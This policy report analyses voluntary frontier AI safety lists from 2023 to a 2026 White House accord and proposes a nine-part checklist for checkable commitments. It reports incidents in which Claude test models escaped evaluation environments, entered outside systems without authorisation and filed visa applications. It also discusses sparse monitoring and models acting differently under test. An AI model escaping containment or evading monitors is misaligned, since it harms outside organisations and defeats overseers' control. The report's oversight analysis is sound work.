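# How voluntary best-practice lists for frontier AI become commitments that can be carried out and checked

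## The voluntary lists and what they ask of developers

Since July 2023, governments and AI companies have produced voluntary lists of what a responsible developer of the most capable AI systems should do, such as test a model before release, guard it against theft, and tell the public what it can and cannot do. No statute requires companies to follow these lists. A company usually joins by announcing that it agrees. Later lists borrow heavily from earlier ones, often word for word, so a reader can trace an item from one list to the next and see what the drafters kept, cut or left vague.

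*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does, so a promise about frontier AI applies to different models each year even if its wording stays the same. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model outside the developer's control, which is why the four earliest lists all include an item on protecting them. *Red-teaming* is testing a model by trying to make it do harmful or forbidden things.

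In this report, a *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards (measures that lower risk). The White House and the G7 call such documents transparency reports. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models in general, including ones it has not yet built. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, counted twelve of these frameworks by March 2025, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) and Preparedness Framework (OpenAI).

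### Why governments began with voluntary lists

Governments cited speed and uncertainty as reasons for using voluntary measures. Legislation is slow, and in 2023 few officials felt sure what it should contain. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government welcomed voluntary measures that companies could adopt "at pace and on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology developed. British officials also worried that heavy rules would stifle innovation among smaller firms.

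The first lists were therefore meant as a stopgap. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies intend their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The G7 group of large industrial democracies asked organisations to follow its own code while governments worked on something more lasting. It was unclear from the start whether such lists would bring legislation closer or reduce the pressure for it, a question Ee and O'Brien raised about the first list in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis for the research organisation GovAI. More than three years later, new voluntary lists were still appearing, including two within four weeks at the end of 2026.

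### The lists of 2023

The first list came from the White House on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, as McKay reported in *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts*.

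The eight commitments cover red-teaming, information sharing, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, marking of AI-generated audio and images, public reports on new models, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. Each has a one-sentence heading followed by a paragraph or more of explanation, which contains most of the substance. For instance, the heading on model weights commits companies only to "invest in" security, but the explanation commits them to give access only to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme to detect insider threats. Other commitments are weak even in their explanations. The one on watermarking covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking tool, and it sets no date for developing the tool.

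The scope of the promises changed between the two announcements. In July they applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September they applied to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model so far. Under the July wording, a company some way behind the leaders could have released one model after another without any of them being covered. Neither wording covers models already on the market, or a new model less powerful than the company's own best.

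A larger gap, according to Ee and O'Brien, is that companies promised to red-team their models but not to do anything in particular with the results. The commitments don't require companies to brief senior staff on the findings before they decide on a release, or to let outside experts test the final version rather than an earlier one. The list also doesn't cover how a company should decide whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download, a question on which the seven signatories disagreed.

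The UK government addressed part of this problem in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, days before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Nobody signed the document, which the government offered as "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies and made clear was not mandatory policy. At the government's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their own safety policies alongside it, according to the announcement *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

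The British menu has nine processes. Six restate things that companies had already promised in July:

- model evaluations and red-teaming
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including for model weights
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI

The drafters combined the White House items on information sharing and public reporting into one and included no counterpart to the item on society's greatest challenges. They added three processes: monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling".

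Responsible capability scaling links test results to decisions, a link Ee and O'Brien had found missing. A company sets out in advance the levels of risk it will not accept, commits to specific safeguards at each level, and prepares to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not ready. The British drafters wanted companies to define each level by specific signs an evaluator can test for, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" about whether a model had reached it. That is probably the most useful sentence in any of the 2023 lists, because it describes a checkable promise. The drafters then conceded that the science of testing models was too young to catch every risk this way.

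The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* three days later, on 30 October. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse the code, but it has no signatories in the way the White House commitments do. Some companies endorsed it immediately. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the code as a way to extend the White House commitments beyond the United States.

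The code calls for eleven actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life.
2. Look for vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment.
3. Report publicly on capabilities and limitations.
4. Share information and report incidents.
5. Develop, carry out and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security.
7. Enable users to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible.
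8. Prioritise research on risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address global challenges.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property, and manage the quality of training data.

The G7 list overlaps heavily with the White House list, and whole sentences about red-teaming, insider threats and watermarks are nearly the same. The fifth action is new. It is an early version of the main addition made at Seoul seven months later, but without a deadline or a description of what the policies must contain. The G7 governments also promised to work with the OECD and others on proposals for monitoring tools to help organisations stay accountable.

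### What Seoul added

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* listed sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined in February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

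The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), have two parts. One is a single paragraph in which the companies affirm that they will implement "current best practices". It repeats all eight items of the White House list in their original order, without the explanatory paragraphs.

| Subject | White House list, September 2023 | Seoul paragraph, May 2024 |
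|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for misuse, societal risks and national security, with five areas that need particular attention | Internal and external, "for severe and novel threats" |
| Information sharing | Among companies and governments, on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that companies set up or join | "to work toward information sharing" |
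| Model weights | Invest in security, limit access to staff who need it, run insider-threat detection | Invest in security |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Encourage reports through bounties, contests or prizes | Encourage reports |
| AI-generated audio and images | Let users recognise them, through provenance data, watermarks or both | Let users recognise them, by no stated method |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and societal risks, with a list of what each report should include | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
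| Research | Societal risks, including bias, discrimination and privacy | Societal risks |
| Social benefit | Use frontier AI on society's greatest challenges, with examples | Use frontier AI on the world's greatest challenges |

On these eight subjects, the Seoul commitments were less precise than the White House commitments of a year before. Nine of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had already accepted the fuller White House wording, but the other seven, including xAI, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, had not.

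The other layer is new. The companies undertake to show how they have met the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Eight numbered undertakings govern what the company must do and what the framework should cover:

- **I.** Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
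- **II.** Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and check whether a model has crossed them.
- **III.** Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
- **IV.** Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
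- **VI.** Adhere to the first five undertakings, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to do so.
- **VII.** Be open with the public about implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- **VIII.** Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

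The duty to publish matters because it has a date and a visible result. Anyone can check a company's website in February 2025 to see whether a framework is there, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company has "prioritised" research on societal risks.

The Seoul text contains no common risk thresholds. Sixteen companies from several continents were unlikely to agree on one for, say, help with biological weapons, so each company has to write its own. Outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with what it wrote. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose comment the UK government published with the announcement, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Undertaking VIII separates the question of whether a framework is good enough from the question of whether the company follows it. People often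 confuse the two, but a company could fully comply with a weak framework.

The weakness is that the company writes the standard, applies it and may rewrite it. Under undertaking IV, development goes ahead if the company judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold it chose. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided that they announce the change and give reasons. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the note does not assign that assessment to anyone.

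At the time, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, called the pledge "more real than almost all other possible kinds of commitments", but complained that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies were following them. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

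### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The newest lists show how little the genre has settled. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November 2026. Press counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, gave six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI. The list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under another name, has nine of each:

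- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia and Domyn.

The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

Some of the content goes beyond the Seoul commitments. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down a model within their control, "including during training and internal use". The White House list largely left out these stages, since its red-teaming and reporting commitments apply to public releases. Governments commit to safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare models. The strongest language is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that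 national authorities establish or recognise, though how much this binds a company depends on whether such standards exist where it works.

The Paris text is weaker on outside testing. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds the qualifier "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders little access today could cite "existing practices" to argue that it need not give them more. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

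The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December 2026. They grew out of a meeting in September at which King Charles III gathered AI leaders at an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions of international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarised all ten:

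1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Caution at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power over the technology should not go unaccountable.
5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
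9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

These are values rather than practices, and several could not serve as commitments because, as with the first, a company cannot keep or break them. The detail beneath the headings is somewhat more usable. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) relayed a Politico report that each principle comes with practical implications, including that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security.

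It is also unclear who has agreed to the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, followed the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, noted that the principles carry no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon only as employers of people who contributed, which is weaker than signing. The foundation also says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but thought it was up to engineers to put them into practice, beginning with clarity about who is accountable at each stage of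 a system's life.

### Three questions that a list leaves open

The voluntary lists are worded loosely enough that two companies can do very different things and both truthfully claim to have kept the same promise. Under the item on model weights, which appears in nearly the same words in the White House and Seoul texts, a developer that hired one more security engineer would have "invested in" cybersecurity. The heading does not specify how strong the protection must be, against which kind of thief, or by when. The phrase "where appropriate" occurs seven times in the Hiroshima code, and each time the organisation making the promise is, in practice, the one that decides what is appropriate. Some of this looseness is reasonable, since a rule that suits a company with a thousand engineers may not suit one with thirty, and testing methods change quickly.

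Outsiders can't easily check whether developers follow the lists, because security arrangements, red-team results and release decisions are internal to the company, and the lists mostly leave it to the company to report on them. In an early case, four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems to government testing before release, and the public learned about their progress from journalists. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounted a Politico report from late April 2024, almost six months after the summit, that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

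None of the six lists contains a penalty for companies that do not follow it. Their force is reputational. Thesis9 argued that a public statement of values gives campaigners, journalists and regulators something to quote back at a company later. That works only if the words are specific enough for the company's conduct to contradict them. Dates make the words more specific, but they do not create a consequence for missing them. Six companies signed the 2026 White House accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on 29 September. The administration has since set deadlines for four commitments in the accord, but LaCasse reported that it was unknown what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed one.

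## Rewriting a list item as a commitment that can be checked

Suppose a company has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. The engineer who has to carry this out needs to know whether a small update to an old model counts, how hard the testers have to try, and who decides what to do if the results are bad. An outsider checking whether the company had kept its promise would need the same answers, and some documents as well.

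An *operational commitment* is a promise specific enough that staff know who must do what, when, and to what standard. A *verifiable commitment* is one with enough evidence for someone outside the company to tell whether the company kept it. A promise can be operational without being verifiable, for example if a company writes a detailed internal rule on testing and follows it every time but gives outsiders no evidence that it did.

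The nine-part checklist below was made for this report and is not a published standard, but earlier documents support several of its parts. The British menu of 2023 recommended risk levels that different observers would apply in the same way. The Seoul commitments include assigning roles and resources. Ee and O'Brien objected that the first White House list did not tie test results to any decision.

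### Nine parts of a checkable promise

1. A responsible person. The promise names a post, such as head of security, whose holder answers for it. If only "the company" is responsible, each team can assume that another team has the job. The person also needs power over the decision at stake. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people who gave the warnings were evidently not the people who decided.

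2. An action that someone can finish, or visibly fail to finish. "Publish", "hire" and "delete" qualify. "Support" and "work toward" do not, because almost any activity satisfies them.

3. The models covered. Without a definition, a company can call a new model an update, or keep it for internal use and treat it as outside the promise. The July 2023 wording, which covered only models beyond the industry frontier, left out every company that was behind the leaders.

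4. A trigger or a date. One-off tasks need a date, and recurring tasks need a trigger such as "before each release". A company that has promised something without either is never late. The date also has to attach to the event that matters, since an auditor hired on time may still take two years to report.

5. A standard of sufficiency, meaning a statement of how much is enough. Two people trying to break a model for an afternoon and forty specialists working on it for six months are both doing red-teaming.

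6. A record that the work leaves behind, such as a log, a signed test report or a contract. Without one, even a company that kept its promise may be unable to show it a year later, when the staff involved have moved on. The record need not be public, but somebody besides its author must be able to get hold of it.

7. A checker, who reads the record and compares it with the promise. If the responsible person is the only reader, mistakes stay in the file. How independent a checker has to be is a harder question, and the answer depends on what is at stake.

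8. A stated consequence. A company needs to say what it will do if a test goes badly, for example delay the release, or the test changes nothing. It also needs to say what follows if it never runs the test, or skipping the test costs nothing.

9. A rule for exceptions. A company may have good reason to ship an urgent security fix before full testing is complete. The rule sets out who can approve that, on what grounds, for how long, and where they write it down. Without a rule, staff facing an emergency must either break the promise or stretch its meaning, and a phrase like "where appropriate" lets them stretch it without telling anyone.

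A promise is operational if it specifies a responsible person, an action, a scope, a date and a standard, and verifiable if it also specifies a record and a checker. The consequence and the rule for exceptions matter most when the promise becomes hard to keep, which is also when outsiders most want to know whether the company will keep it. A promise can have all nine parts and still not be ambitious, for example if it commits the company to a test that no model would ever fail.

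### The September accord

The 2026 White House accord is a good test case because the same companies made the same four promises twice, about nine weeks apart, and the later version was more specific. President Trump signed the first version on 29 September with one executive from each of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the first White House list in 2023, are not among the six. Most news reports call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump, on the same day, ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

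The accord followed a series of incidents in which models got out of their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

The text itself takes up a single page, with the signatures on another. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted at length:

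1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. It does so during both training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack into or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
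3. An independent external auditor or evaluator. The outsider assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

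The accord is stronger than the earlier lists on one of the nine parts. It separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them, and it adds checks from outside the company and from the board. Under the Seoul commitments, a company only had to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". The first layer also covers both training and deployment, which matters because the Claude incidents began in evaluation environments, before any release.

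The standard is weak because the internal team and the auditor both check that controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a monitor to review one in every thousand actions its models take. An auditor who found it doing so would have to report that it was operating as intended, even if the other 999 actions included a break-in. The September text calls for "robust" controls but doesn't define the word, so it doesn't clearly rule out such a monitor.

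It also had no dates. On 2 December a signatory that had done nothing at all since September would not have been late.

### The December deadlines

Between the two versions, the administration made arrangements to follow the accord. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes who does what. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

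Shortly after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the task force's first action. The warning does not include a notification deadline in hours or what the government would do if a company missed it.

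On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed dates, which the White House published that evening in a statement on X. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five items that now have a deadline. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) adds that the companies must draft cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the December date.

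The table shows the two versions side by side. The December quotations come from a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Layer | September 2026 | December 2026 | Still blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" | Announce a process and timeline by 31 December for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas"; "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January | What the minimum is; when the controls themselves must be working |
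| Internal team | "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | "form an internal team" by 31 December "to monitor model safety" | Who leads it, how large it is, and whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor | "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work | "hire an external auditor" by 31 December "to monitor model safety" | When the audit must finish, what standard it applies, and what the auditor may see or publish |
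| Board committee | An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the other layers and ensures that the company fixes problems | The company "will aim to have" such a committee meet by 31 January to review compliance | What the committee does if it finds a failure; whether anyone outside learns of it |

The main improvement in the December statement is that it adds dates, but some of its wording is looser. The September text required an independent auditor to assess the company's controls. The December statement leaves out "independent" and has the auditor monitor model safety, which is closer to running a control than to checking one. The internal team's task changed in the same way. The signatories may well regard the December statement as a timetable for the September text, in which case the fuller wording still applies, but a company that preferred the weaker reading could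 quote the later document.

The commitment on the board meeting is even weaker. The White House wrote "aim" where The News International wrote that the committees must hold their first meeting by the end of January. A company whose committee first met in March could truthfully say that it had aimed for January.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem. The committee must review compliance (check whether the company did what it promised) by 31 January, the same day the minimum standards are due and only a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. As Stan noted, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The committee could therefore meet on time with no audit report to read and with standards the company had adopted only that day. This would still be useful as a first meeting, but the committee could do little to check compliance.

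Going through the nine parts one at a time gives a similar picture.

| Part | After September | After December |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Blank: a company, a team and a committee, but no named post | Blank |
| Action | Partly filled: "monitor", "ensure", "oversee" | Filled for the first steps: form, hire, announce, adopt |
| Models covered | Partly filled: "frontier models" in training and deployment, with no definition | No change |
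| Trigger or date | Blank | Filled for the first steps; blank for finished audits, working controls and anything that recurs |
| Standard | Blank in practice: "robust", "as intended" | Each company to adopt its own minimum by 31 January |
| Record | Partly filled: reports to the board committee | One public item, the roadmap; no stated duty to publish standards or audit results |
| Checker | Filled: internal team, auditor, board committee | Filled, with less detail about the auditor |
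| Consequence | Partly filled: the company should fix problems | Blank for a missed deadline |
| Exceptions | Blank | Blank, though "aim" leaves room for one |

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointed to some of the same gaps, including the lack of penalties and of a deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. Faisal also found that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor were not defined. The Reuters quotation omits some words there, so the full statement may be clearer. The planned roadmaps suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity are two of the areas. Chemical threats, which the September text named, are not mentioned in the December reports.

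Musk signed for xAI in September, but the December statement lists SpaceX, another company he runs. This change matters more here than it might in most agreements, because the fourth layer depends on a board of directors and it is unclear which company's board that is.

Under the reported terms, companies have to announce only their roadmaps publicly, so on 1 January 2027 a journalist will be able to check whether each company has done so. The journalist could also ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but the terms don't oblige the company to answer, name the firm or describe the contract. The accord's working group is the obvious body to collect this information. Faisal reported that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient for the companies but doesn't give the public any more information.

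A company could meet every December deadline and change very little. It could give two existing employees a new job title, hire an auditor whose work starts in the autumn, publish a roadmap that ends in 2029 and adopt a page of minimum standards that it already meets. There is no evidence that any signatory plans to do this, but the wording gives no way to tell such a company from one that takes the accord seriously. Serious companies have as much reason as anyone to want the wording fixed.

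### The auditor layer, written out in full

The third layer is the easiest to complete because the missing pieces are familiar from other kinds of audit. The version below focuses on models entering outside systems without permission, the danger that led to the accord.

*Illustration only. No company has agreed to this wording, and the numbers are placeholders.*

- **Responsible person:** The chief risk officer hires the auditor and secures its access to systems, logs and staff. The independent board committee approves the choice of auditor.
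- **Action:** The auditor tests whether the company's controls detect and block attempts by its models to enter outside computer systems without permission.
- **Models covered:** Every model at least as capable as the company's best public model on a published set of tests, including models that only the company's own staff use.
- **Dates and trigger:** The company signs the contract by 31 December 2026. The auditor delivers a first report by 30 June 2027 and another every six months. If a covered model enters an outside system without permission, the auditor delivers an extra report within 30 days.
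- **Standard:** The auditor stages 200 attempts that the company has not seen in advance. The controls pass if they block all 200 and alert a member of staff within 15 minutes in at least 190.
- **Record:** The auditor sends the full report to the board committee and to the government's working group on the accord. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary naming the auditor, the models tested, the results, and any access that the company refused.
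- **Checker:** The board committee compares the report with this commitment. The working group announces whether the report arrived on time.
- **Consequence:** If the controls fail, the company disconnects the affected models from the internet until the controls pass a new test. If a report is late, the company releases no new covered model until the auditor delivers it.
- **Exceptions:** Only the board committee may extend a deadline, once per report and by no more than 30 days. The company publishes the extension and the reason for it on the same day.

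At the end of July 2027, anyone could look for the first summary. If it were missing and the company had announced no extension, readers could tell that the company had broken its promise without having to agree on what "robust" means.

Nobody knows whether 190 alerts out of 200 is the right bar, and a company that knew roughly what the staged attempts looked like could tune its controls to catch those while still missing others. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Disconnecting a model that staff use every day would be expensive, so a company negotiating over this text would probably fight hardest over the standard and the consequence. The other items, naming an officer, setting a date for the report and publishing a summary, are mostly administrative and would cost a large developer very little.

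### Loose wording against precise wording

The administration kept the wording loose on purpose. Basu described the accord as "deliberately light-touch". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

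Loose wording can be defended on the grounds that the science moves quickly, and a precise rule can be out of date before anyone has finished applying it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a similar point about Congress's own work, saying that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House task force report, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If nobody yet knows the best way to keep a model inside its test environment, it may be better for six companies to try six methods and compare them than for all six to adopt a mediocre one. They could do so at the regular meetings on standards that the accord calls for. Loose wording is also easier to agree on. These companies compete fiercely, and Amodei has been pressing for a slower pace of development while others have not. Fewer of them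 might have signed a text with pass marks and penalties.

Londono (2026) assessed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londono saw it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics of the accord mostly objected to its lack of enforcement. Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and quoted Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race that drives unsafe decisions. On that view, better drafting would not help, because a company can drop even a perfectly specified promise. But a specific promise lets others see when a company has dropped it,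 and a future law would need the same nine parts.

The signatories disagreed about how finished the accord was. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The deadlines set in December supported the first view. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The parties chose the dates without any new scientific discovery about how to control models, and could have done so in September.

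Fast-changing science is a good reason to keep one of the nine parts open, the standard of sufficiency, and perhaps to let companies choose their methods. It doesn't justify leaving out who is responsible, when the auditor reports, who reads the report or what the company publishes, because those don't depend on the state of the science. Where a standard is premature, a company can still commit to having the auditor describe what it tested, what it could not test and how confident it is. If the commitment needs to change later, the company can publish a dated revision with its reasons. This gives the company as much flexibility as a vague phrase does, and lets outsiders see when the company uses that flexibility.

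Trump raised a different objection to outside checks, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The accord asks each company to hire an outside auditor to do this. If he is right, that is a reason to specify the auditor's access and expertise more carefully, because an auditor with neither could approve almost anything.

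It is still not settled who writes the standard. Under the December terms, each company adopts its own minimum. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, which could produce a common standard. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' standards are due. If the companies publish those standards, anyone, including the task force, will be able to compare how the six companies define "minimum".

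## How developers built the lists into their safety frameworks

All six signatories of the White House accord had already published safety frameworks when they signed it, as they had promised under the Seoul commitments. These frameworks are the fullest evidence of how developers apply a voluntary list when they have to write the details themselves.

### From company policies to the Seoul list and back

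The first frameworks predate the Seoul commitments. METR put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, according to its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from these three policies. The Seoul promise was therefore easy for these three companies to keep, because they had already done what the other thirteen were promising to do.

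Companies and outsiders still borrow from each other. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites the British menu of October 2023, METR's index of frameworks, and pages by Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) credits METR's original proposal. A developer writing a framework today can take most of the structure from a competitor's, and METR also offers example drafts.

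### Who published, and who did not

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the index that Google DeepMind cites, showed the following position among the twenty Seoul signatories in early 2025:

- **A safety framework (12):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Something narrower (2):** IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks. Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on the user's own phone or computer.
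- **No framework (6):** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

METR listed xAI's framework as a draft. Of the twelve, only Magic and Nvidia were not among the original Seoul signatories.

The total then stopped growing, and in December 2025 METR still counted the same twelve companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that twelve companies "published or updated" frameworks during 2025, which could be misread as twelve new frameworks.

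The evidence for 2026 is less complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, covers evidence up to 3 June. It found no published framework at Z.ai, the name that Zhipu AI now uses, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. For the remaining four, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, the most recent evidence is the December 2025 count. Twelve of twenty is therefore the best available figure for late 2026, though one of those four may have published a framework since then without METR or the Institute recording it.

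Developers have repeatedly revised their existing frameworks. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, and Google DeepMind is on the fourth version of its framework. Anyone checking a company's conduct needs to know which version was in force at the time.

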